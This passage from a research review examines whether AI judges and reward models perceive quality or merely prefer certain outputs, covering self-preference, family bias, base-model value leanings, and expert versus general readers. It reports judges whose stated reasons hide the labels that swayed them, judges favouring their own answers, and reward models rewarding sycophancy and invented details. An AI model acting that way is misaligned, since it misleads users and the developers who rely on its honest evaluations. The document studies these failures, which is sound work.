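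*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, all now old models, and to labels such as the writer's education and ethnicity. Usually, none or almost none of the judges' reasons mentioned the label, with some exceptions for dates. On factual questions, the date appeared in 57% of Qwen3 235B's reasons and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 percentage points. On stories, the swap shifted the same two judges' choices by about 30 points, and the date appeared in 5% and 0% of their reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on stories shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date.

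So a judge's failure to mention a wrong figure isn't good evidence that it missed the error. The labels influenced verdicts without appearing in the reasons, and a fault in an answer could do the same. Mentioning a factor also doesn't show that the judge has corrected for it, as Qwen's and Gemma's date-dependent choices illustrate.

### Generating an answer and endorsing it

The Codex criterion also allows researchers to infer an ability from a related task, for example that a judge can recognise a correct solution because it can solve the problem. This inference can be wrong, because language models sometimes reject answers that they generated themselves and endorse answers that they would be unlikely to generate. Researchers call this inconsistency the generator-validator gap.

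*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small model. Its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it answered no. It also answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as the completion of "A poodle is a kind of".

They measured the gap by giving each answer two scores. If the model generates the answer with probability p, the generator score is log[p / (1 − p)]. The validator score is log[P("yes") / P("no")] when someone asks the model whether the answer is right. In a perfectly consistent model, the two scores would rise and fall together. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories, such as the poodle one, and 0.58 on finding substitutes for a word in a sentence. Some of that agreement reflects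 only the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Among the correct answers alone, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.33.

These were small models giving short answers, so the figures don't apply to judges comparing long texts. They do weaken the inference that a model that can produce a good answer can also recognise one. A judge that can't produce a good answer may also still recognise one. When a model's generated answer and its judgement disagree, it isn't obvious which represents what the model "knows". For olives the generated answer was right, but a fluent completion can also be a common mistake that the model would reject if asked to judge it.

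Making the model's endorsements consistent with its generated answers doesn't settle the question either. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model so that both followed the same ranking. On the category questions, the correlation between them rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the model's score for telling right answers from wrong ones when asked fell from 97.0 to 93.5. On word replacement, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and the endorsements became slightly more accurate, but the model almost entirely lost its tendency to rank correct words highly when generating.

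## Is a judge that favours its own writing biased or right?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs that it, or a related model, produced. Suppose the judge that missed the error in the library example had written summary B itself. Its choice of B over A would look like self-preference, but it may have misread the saving in the council's report both while writing and while judging, and it might have accepted the same mistake from any other writer. Counting how often a judge votes for itself can't establish self-preference, because its answer may really be better or it may be guessing.

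A hypothetical judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 250 questions, where exactly one of the two answers is right each time. Its own answer is right on 150 questions, and it votes for itself on 120 of those. It also votes for itself on 45 of the 100 questions it got wrong. Altogether it votes for itself 66% of the time, only 6 points more than the 60% of the time it was right. The difference is small because its 45 wrong votes for itself are partly offset by 30 wrong votes for the rival. Even those 45 votes may not be favouritism, because a judge that couldn't tell which answer was right would cast about as many by guessing.

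### Recognising one's own text

Much of the research on this question responds to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text, and fine-tuning increased both tendencies.

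If recognition causes the favouritism, the fault lies in the judge's preference, because the judge correctly identifies who wrote the text but gives weight to authorship, which is irrelevant to quality. The correlation between recognition and favouritism doesn't establish that one causes the other, because a distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more attractive to the judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, also object to how Panickssery and colleagues measured self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues compared the scores a judge gave its own texts with the scores it gave other models' texts, so an unbiased judge that wrote better than the other models would look biased.

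### Questions with checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers they could check. They tested 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders. They counted a judge's vote for itself as legitimate if its answer was right and the other was wrong, and harmful if the reverse was true.

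Stronger models voted for themselves more often, and most of those votes were correct. A model's accuracy on the tasks correlated with how often it voted for itself (0.77 to 0.82) and with its accuracy as a judge (0.71 to 0.90). On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were correct. On the other two kinds of task, the share was between 81% and 89% for both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

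Stronger models also tended to be worse judges of their own mistakes. When Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on maths and 73% on multiple choice. Most of a strong model's votes for itself can still be legitimate, because it is seldom wrong. If a judge answered 90 of 100 problems correctly and voted for itself on all of those and on 9 of the other 10, 91% of its votes for itself would be legitimate even though it had missed nearly all its own errors. A developer who used it to check its own work would get good verdicts on most answers but poor verdicts on the incorrect ones.

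Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that judges cast fewer harmful votes when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and fewest when they reasoned at length. But the judges that reasoned at length were separately trained models, so their training may explain part of the improvement.

### Adjusting for quality with human ratings

Summaries and advice have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings as an independent measure of quality. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for each attribute, their model of a judge's score is

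judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

Here δ is the judge's general leniency, β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, γ is its bias towards its own outputs, and λ is its bias towards outputs from its model family. Suppose that δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, and that human raters give the judge's answer and an unrelated model's answer the same score of 0.5. The judge would give its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. If its own answer were really better, the human score would be higher too, so the improvement wouldn't count as bias.

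Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged one another's answers on six attributes, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained human raters also scored every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted, particularly for faithfulness. The biases were small, about 0.02 on a scale that ran up to 1, but comparable to the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

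The estimate of γ includes anything that affects the judge's scores but not the raters'. If a judge detected a real strength in its own answers that the raters had missed, it would look biased. The raters' agreement was low after allowing for chance (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), although all three gave the same mark 81% of the time. Replacing the human scores with those of judges from other model families produced similar results, but those judges may share some of the preferences of the judge being tested.

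For GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger on logical correctness than on other attributes. This might be because these judges repeated their own mistakes. A model that has learned a false fact may include it in an answer and later mark that answer as correct, even if it has no tendency to favour itself.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for judges that can't tell which answer is right. For each question that a judge got wrong, they found other models that had also got it wrong. They then compared two probabilities:

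excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

Both wrong answers compete against the same better answer, and the researchers average the excess over all the questions. Here is the calculation for the judge that was wrong on 100 questions, alongside a judge with a real self-preference:

| | Judge that can't tell | Judge that favours itself |
|---|---|---|
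| Votes for its own wrong answer | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Votes for another model's wrong answer | 45 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Excess | 0 points | 25 points |

Both judges vote for their own wrong answers equally often. One can't tell which answer is better and is just as likely to accept another model's mistake, so its problem is perception, not self-preference. The other favours itself: it can usually identify the better answer, but does so much less often when the worse answer is its own.

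Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The correction also changed which judges looked most biased. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5 3B voted for its own wrong answers 50.1% of the time, the highest raw rate of the 11 judges, but its excess was −0.4 points. Qwen2.5 72B had the largest excess, 10.3 points, despite a raw rate of 25.8%.

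On the kind of news summaries Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This may reflect differences in quality rather than a bias against themselves, since some of the comparison models were newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. The researchers matched summaries that had lost to the same rival, but one could have been slightly worse than the rival and the other much worse.

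The latest version of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives conflicting accounts of the overall effect. According to the abstract, the findings that stayed significant cover 89.6% of total self-preference, but according to the conclusion, only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the baseline. The second figure fits the results for individual judges better. The original measure was the raw rate at which judges voted for their own wrong answers, which will be well above zero for any judge that sometimes guesses. A reduction of about 90% is therefore stronger evidence that the measure was poor than that there is little self-preference.

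The excess could also come from repeated mistakes. A judge that has learned a false fact will tend to accept its own wrong answer while rejecting a different wrong answer from another model. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the cases where the judge and the other model had reached the same wrong answer. Across the maths, multiple-choice and programming tasks, the average excess was still 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8 for Qwen2.5 72B. Only the final answers matched, so these judges may have found their own reasoning more convincing. The strongest judges also made few errors to study, and Qwen2.5 72B's excess of 20 points on maths comes from only 20 wrong answers.

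The same control weakens the case for longer reasoning as a remedy. When five judges reasoned step by step before voting, the excess fell for all five on multiple-choice questions but rose for three on maths. The comparison is rough because the judges got different numbers of questions wrong with and without reasoning.

### Does a judge favour its relatives?

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 open-ended prompts. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

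An obvious measure of a judge's bias towards its own family is its support for that family minus its average support for the others. Across the four families, this measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of their answers. On this measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest in the panel, favoured its own family by 16 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, showed almost no bias.

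Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges rated the same model family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a lift of 7.6 points. For Yi's answers the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, again a lift of 7.6 points. Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's 3.4, so all four judges favoured their own family's answers. A difference in quality that every judge recognised equally would cancel out of this calculation. Adding human verdicts to the statistical analysis barely changed the result on the 248 comparisons that had them.

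They then measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first 400 characters of each answer, given the text before them. On average, the judges gave tokens about twice the probability when a model from their own family had written the answer. After the researchers added this measure to the analysis, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on a log-odds scale, but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that likelihood caused 61% of the bias, since something else could make a family's text both easier to predict and more highly rated.

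### Is a liking for familiar text a failure of perception?

If likelihood influences verdicts, it could do so in two ways. A judge may mark a text as clearer or more accurate than it is because the text is easy to predict. That would be a failure of perception, much as the tails in the Müller-Lyer illusion make a line look longer. Or the judge may mark clarity and accuracy correctly but choose the more familiar text, which would be a preference. A researcher could test this by having another model reword an answer without changing its content. If the judge then lowered its mark for accuracy, familiarity must have affected its assessment of accuracy. If only its overall verdict changed, preference would be the better explanation.

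Spiliopoulou and colleagues' results give some support to the perceptual explanation. Their judges scored each attribute separately, so how they weighted the attributes should have mattered little, yet some still favoured their own answers. But this could also happen if a judge applied a lower standard to familiar text or let its overall opinion of an answer affect every mark.

A judge's probabilities measure how predictable a text is to that judge, while the user presumably cares how readable it is to people. Predictable wording can be easier to read, so favouring familiar text might seem reasonable. But a judge that used its own ease of prediction to assess readability would be sensible to value readability and still perceive it inaccurately. Something similar might explain why some reward models lean towards the base models they came from, and why AI judges may favour AI-written stories.

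### Changing the judge's activations

Barzdukas and colleagues went beyond correlations by changing a judge's internal activations. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and used a majority vote of three other models to decide which summary was better. They then built steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One method subtracted the average activations for biased votes from the average for unbiased votes. The other adjusted the vector step by step until it made the desired vote more likely.

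Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, while a prompt warning the judge about self-preference reversed none. The researchers built two of those three vectors from comparisons that hid the authors' identities. Because changing the activations changed the verdicts, this experiment is stronger evidence about causes than the correlation with likelihood.

The same three vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the judge's justified votes for itself. The two that used averaging reversed about 90% of those votes, but only 20–23% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. They seem to have pushed the judge towards the other summary regardless of which was better, much as moving a threshold changes a judge's verdicts without improving its sensitivity. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes (49%) but reversed only 11% of the justified ones.

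The vectors also may not have acted on self-preference. The experiment used one small judge and one rival, so a vector could have made the judge favour GPT-3.5's style. Roytburg and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later warned that such interventions may act on noise in difficult comparisons. Applying the vectors when the judge compares two other models' summaries would help settle this, because a vector that acted only on self-preference should leave those verdicts unchanged.

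## Do reward models learn to recognise quality or to copy a preference?

Unlike a prompted judge, which receives its standard in words, a reward model infers its standard from raters' choices. It can therefore inherit mistakes from the raters as well as from the language model it is built on.

### From labelled pairs to a score

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual way to build a reward model:

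1. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.
2. A pretrained language model reads the prompt and one of the answers. Developers take its activations at the last token, a list of numbers written h.
3. A new layer multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds the results. The total is the answer's score, r.
4. After scoring the other answer in the same way, the training program adjusts the weights, and usually the language model too, to reduce the loss.

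The loss for one pair is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))]

The expression in square brackets is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and the program would make a larger correction.

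Pretraining matters at the second step. If one summary gave the saving as £4 million and another as £400,000, but h were identical for both, no set of weights could score them differently. The labels matter at the fourth step, where they determine which differences in h raise the score. Training on the labels also changes the language model, which can sharpen or blur those differences, but there is far less preference data than pretraining text.

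A label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. One rater may choose summary B without checking the saving, while another notices the wrong figure but chooses B for its richness. Both produce the same label, and the reward model will learn from it that wrong figures matter little, even if h encodes the error. The reward model can therefore come to give errors low priority because raters failed to perceive them.

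### Changing the base model or the labels

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models from various base models and datasets. In most parts of the benchmark, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The part called "Focus" measures whether a model prefers answers that address the question. The Tulu dataset has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has about 80,000 pairs from existing collections.

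| Base model | Training data | Factuality | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 63.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 66.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3% | 61.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1% | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 74.7% | 71.6% | 81.4% |

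With the Llama base model, switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowered the factuality score by 13 points and raised the focus score by 16. Both versions started with the same ability to detect factual errors, so training on the Skywork labels probably led the reward model to give those errors less weight. Dataset size may also have contributed.

Malik and colleagues attribute reward models' performance on maths to the base model. Qwen models are good at maths, and the best reward models built on the 7B version outscored one built on a Llama model ten times as large. But when trained on Tulu data alone, the Qwen and Llama reward models scored almost the same. An ability in the base model may therefore have little effect on the scores unless the training data brings it out. Each figure in the table is the best of several training runs, so small differences mean little.

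An experiment with flipped labels more clearly separates a reward model's ability to tell answers apart from its preference between them. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on Tulu data in which they had swapped the preferred and rejected answers. One of these models scored 6.1% on the benchmark, while models with the same base and settings but normal labels scored about 60%. A model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have scored about 25%. The model that scored 6.1% must therefore have been able to distinguish them, and it gave the right ones low scores because it had been trained to.

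### A preference that no single score can express

A reward model can also fit its raters badly because the raters disagree. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from failures of representation. They start from the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows the exact share of raters who prefer each answer.

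Let p be the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, and q the share that the reward model predicts. Let m be the average share once we merge all the answers that the model's representation can't tell apart. Then, averaging over pairs,

excess loss = D(p, m) + D(m, q)

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p. The first term is the loss due to the representation, and the second is the loss due to preferences that the scores fail to express.

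Suppose three equal groups of raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a share of two-thirds when the scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C, which puts A 1.39 above C. But C would also have to score 0.69 more than A, so no set of scores fits all three results.

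The best compromise is to give all three answers the same score, so that the model predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss per comparison is then D(2/3, 1/2), or about 0.057 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and all of it falls in the second term. Every rater saw every difference between the answers, and the reward model may have represented them all too.

Now suppose that the representation treats A and C as identical. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, but only one-third prefer C to B, so the merged answer beats B half the time. The model again gives equal scores, predicts 50% for every pair and has an excess loss of 0.057 nats, but the whole loss is now in the first term. Two reward models can therefore give identical scores and have identical losses, although only one of them has a perceptual failure. Improving that model's representation would move the loss from the first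 term to the second without reducing it.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human votes on chatbots. As they made the representation more detailed, the first term fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a richer representation can make the fit worse. The rise in the total beyond that level probably comes from imperfect fitting. A reward model could ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so with ideal fitting its loss would be no higher.

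Cycles may also be a small part of the problem in practice, since they accounted for little of the variation in the chatbot votes that Xing analysed.

### Love and freedom

Raters' choices leave many comparisons unsettled, and the base model can influence how a reward model scores the rest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

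The new study used ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Christian and colleagues compared the ranks of 263 words that experts had sorted into two psychological categories: "agency", which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and "communion", which covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

When scoring words for "the greatest thing", the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

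The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the reward models were not scoring words highly merely because they were familiar answers. In a second set of words, on moral themes, Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those results look more like a preference for certain words than support for the values they name.

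Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities the underlying language models gave to these words, even before instruction training. They then asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Training with a reward r changes a model's probability for each answer from p to q, where q is proportional to p × e^(βr) and β sets the strength of the reward. Solving for r gives log(q/p), apart from constants, so the difference between any two language models can be treated as a reward.

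Raw log ratios can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each one by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

If Gemma gave a word a probability of 10% and Llama gave it 40%, the score would be 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. As an answer for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew as the models got larger.

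### How much data removes the inheritance?

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, but it levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

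They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and counteracting it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. That figure doesn't apply to every model family. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between them and either of the other families. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

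The raters can't be the cause of a difference between reward models trained on identical labels. Poor perception is also an unlikely cause, because the question has no correct answer and both language models can produce both words. The most likely explanation is that preference datasets seldom make raters choose between love and freedom, so training leaves much of the base model's leaning in place. In this respect, the reward models neither recognise quality nor copy their raters.

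It is less clear how much this affects ordinary answers. Most of the evidence concerns single words, although an earlier search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns. Christian and colleagues use the highest-scoring words to infer how training with these rewards affects language models.

### Familiar answers and arbitrary favourites

Malik and colleagues found another effect of the base model. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, then grouped the reward models by base model and compared the groups' rankings. Each group ranked answers from its own base model or a close relative slightly higher than the other groups did. Like Awuni and colleagues' test, this comparison accounts for differences in answer quality.

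The lean remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models with the same training data. Reward models also favoured Tulu's answers more when they were trained on Tulu data, which includes answers from a Tulu model. As with prompted judges, these results don't show whether familiarity raises a reward model's estimate of a text's quality or adds to the score separately from that estimate.

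One part of *RewardBench 2* tests whether reward models have arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, such as the seven correct answers to "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two sets is larger than the spread among the correct answers. With both datasets combined, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 8B SFT scored 87.6%, 76.4% and 60.6%, respectively. Arbitrary preferences may account for some of the low scores, but a reward model also loses marks for ranking a wrong answer above a right one, which could be a failure of perception.

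### Rewards for length, style and agreement

Reward models can also learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time, and the accurate one 55% of the time when two answers differ only in a subtle factual error. If the two effects add up, the reward model learns a bonus of log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, for the longer answer and a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, for the accurate one. A long answer with the error then outscores a short, accurate one by about 0.2.

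The 55% could mean that only 10% of raters noticed the error and the rest split evenly (10% + 45% = 55%), or that every rater noticed it but gave it little weight. The reward model learns the same bonus in both cases. Giving raters more time or a source to check would improve the labels in the first case, but in the second the developer would need different instructions or raters.

Headings, bullet points, a confident tone and agreement with the user (known as sycophancy) can raise an answer's score in the same way. A rater may mark a sycophantic answer as correct because they share the user's false belief, or may know it is false but prefer its politeness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. That result alone doesn't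 show whether the raters missed the falsehood or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway.

A correct verdict can be just as hard to interpret. Huo and colleagues describe a reward model that scored two answers about the function of mitochondria. It gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long, inaccurate one. The difference implies a 90% preference for the correct answer, but the model might have been responding to accuracy, brevity or both. Scoring a long, correct answer and a short, inaccurate one as well would separate the two attributes.

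### Probing six attributes

Huo and colleagues also examined the internal representations of reward models, using the benchmark MRMBench. They trained a separate probe on h for each of six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, each probe chose between two labels, such as "succinct" and "verbose". A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the instruction-trained version of the same model. Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps reward models represent what people prefer.

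Harmlessness improved most, from 80.4% to 90.9%, while the other five attributes rose by 2 to 5 points. The comparison may not isolate the effect of preference training, because Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as also trained on preference data.

The results for verbosity and complexity look particularly weak. At least six reward models scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, and even more scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. We would expect identical scores if the probes had given every answer the most common label. In the training data, 75% of the answers were "succinct" and 87% were "basic", so a probe could score well without using any information in h. The labels for harmlessness were nearly balanced, so the gain there is more convincing.

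A 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, which is close to guessing because the labels are balanced. A Gemma baseline of similar size scored 68.7%. Preference training may have removed information about harm from h, or at least made it harder to extract with a simple probe.

A successful probe doesn't show that the attribute affects the reward model's scores. Huo and colleagues tried to find out which attributes affect the scores by measuring how close h is to the typical activations for each label. They take a small distance as a sign that the score relies on that attribute. But closeness only shows that an answer's activations resemble those of other answers with the same label. The final layer could still give the attribute a weight of zero.

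They also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs and used each one to train a language model. For every attribute, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the resulting language model beat its starting version. This suggests the probes measure something useful, although more training data may have improved both results for other reasons.

### How optimisation exposes both kinds of error

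A small error in a reward model can have a large effect once developers select for high scores. Suppose one answer in ten contains an impressive invented detail, and the reward model scores every such answer above all the others. A randomly chosen answer has the detail 10% of the time. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has it whenever at least one of them does, which happens 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). The result is the same whether the reward model failed to detect that the detail was false or detected it and scored the answer highly anyway.

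Longer training could distinguish the two causes. In the library example, the judge that misses the error gives no reward for correcting the figure in summary B, while the judge that puts richness first gives a small one. A model trained against the second judge could therefore learn to avoid errors where this barely reduced richness. If errors persist even in those cases, the judge is probably failing to notice them.

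Training a language model towards high-scoring answers also changes the answers the reward model has to score. Dong and colleagues show that this shift can raise or lower the average error of the reward model's representation. The error rises if the representation is worst on the highest-scoring answers. They also cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which measured how reward scores and true quality diverge as optimisation increases.

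Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* track how well they select answers and how well they train a language model. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with how well each one picked the best of 16 answers. The team then used 17 of these reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Nine reward models from the same family as Tulu, trained on similar prompts, raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%.

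Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, between 69.4% and 72.9%, and were the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers. Yet they raised Tulu's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Being better at recognising good answers in a fixed set didn't make them better for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base and the model in training, but the experiment doesn't establish how the mismatch makes training less effective. More predictably, the reward model with flipped labels that scored 6.1% lowered Tulu's average to 38.0.

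During training, Huo and colleagues discarded the answers whose rewards they trusted least, which were those with activations far from all the typical ones for their six attributes. The trained model then beat its starting version 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% when they kept every answer and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. The rewards for unfamiliar answers were probably less reliable, but the filter can't catch errors that the reward model makes on familiar ones, such as consistently scoring longer answers higher.

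## Can AI judges tell good writing from bad when readers disagree?

A reward model learns the preferences of its raters, and in creative writing those preferences depend heavily on who the raters are. Readers with and without literary training can reach opposite verdicts on the same passages. Anyone who checks an AI judge against human opinion must therefore choose whose opinion to use.

### Trained readers and general readers

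For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, wrote passages from the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

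Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. In a choice between two passages, this squares the ordinary odds. If readers pick the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds ratio is (0.74 / 0.26)², or about 8.1. The odds ratios therefore look more dramatic than the shares of votes behind them, which appear here in brackets:

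| AI passages | Readers | Closer in style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompted | General | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. Fine-tuning the AI reversed the experts' preference, so they can't have been objecting to AI authorship as such. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report the same reversal in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, with experts preferring the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards.

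Experts also agreed with each other more about the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but readers who chose almost at random would produce it too. Showing readers the same pairs again some weeks later would help separate the two explanations, because readers with stable tastes should mostly repeat their choices.

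It is also unclear whether general readers missed the faults that bothered the experts, such as clichés, or noticed them and didn't mind. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those with high detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers' choices were much less strongly related to the scores.

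The readers' explanations are consistent with a difference in either perception or preference. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Asking both groups to underline every cliché would more directly test what they can perceive.

### Two profiles of reader

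Other comparisons of human and AI stories conflict in a similar way. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five of them, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Readers preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time in a study of business students, but only 2.2% of the time in a study of literary experts.

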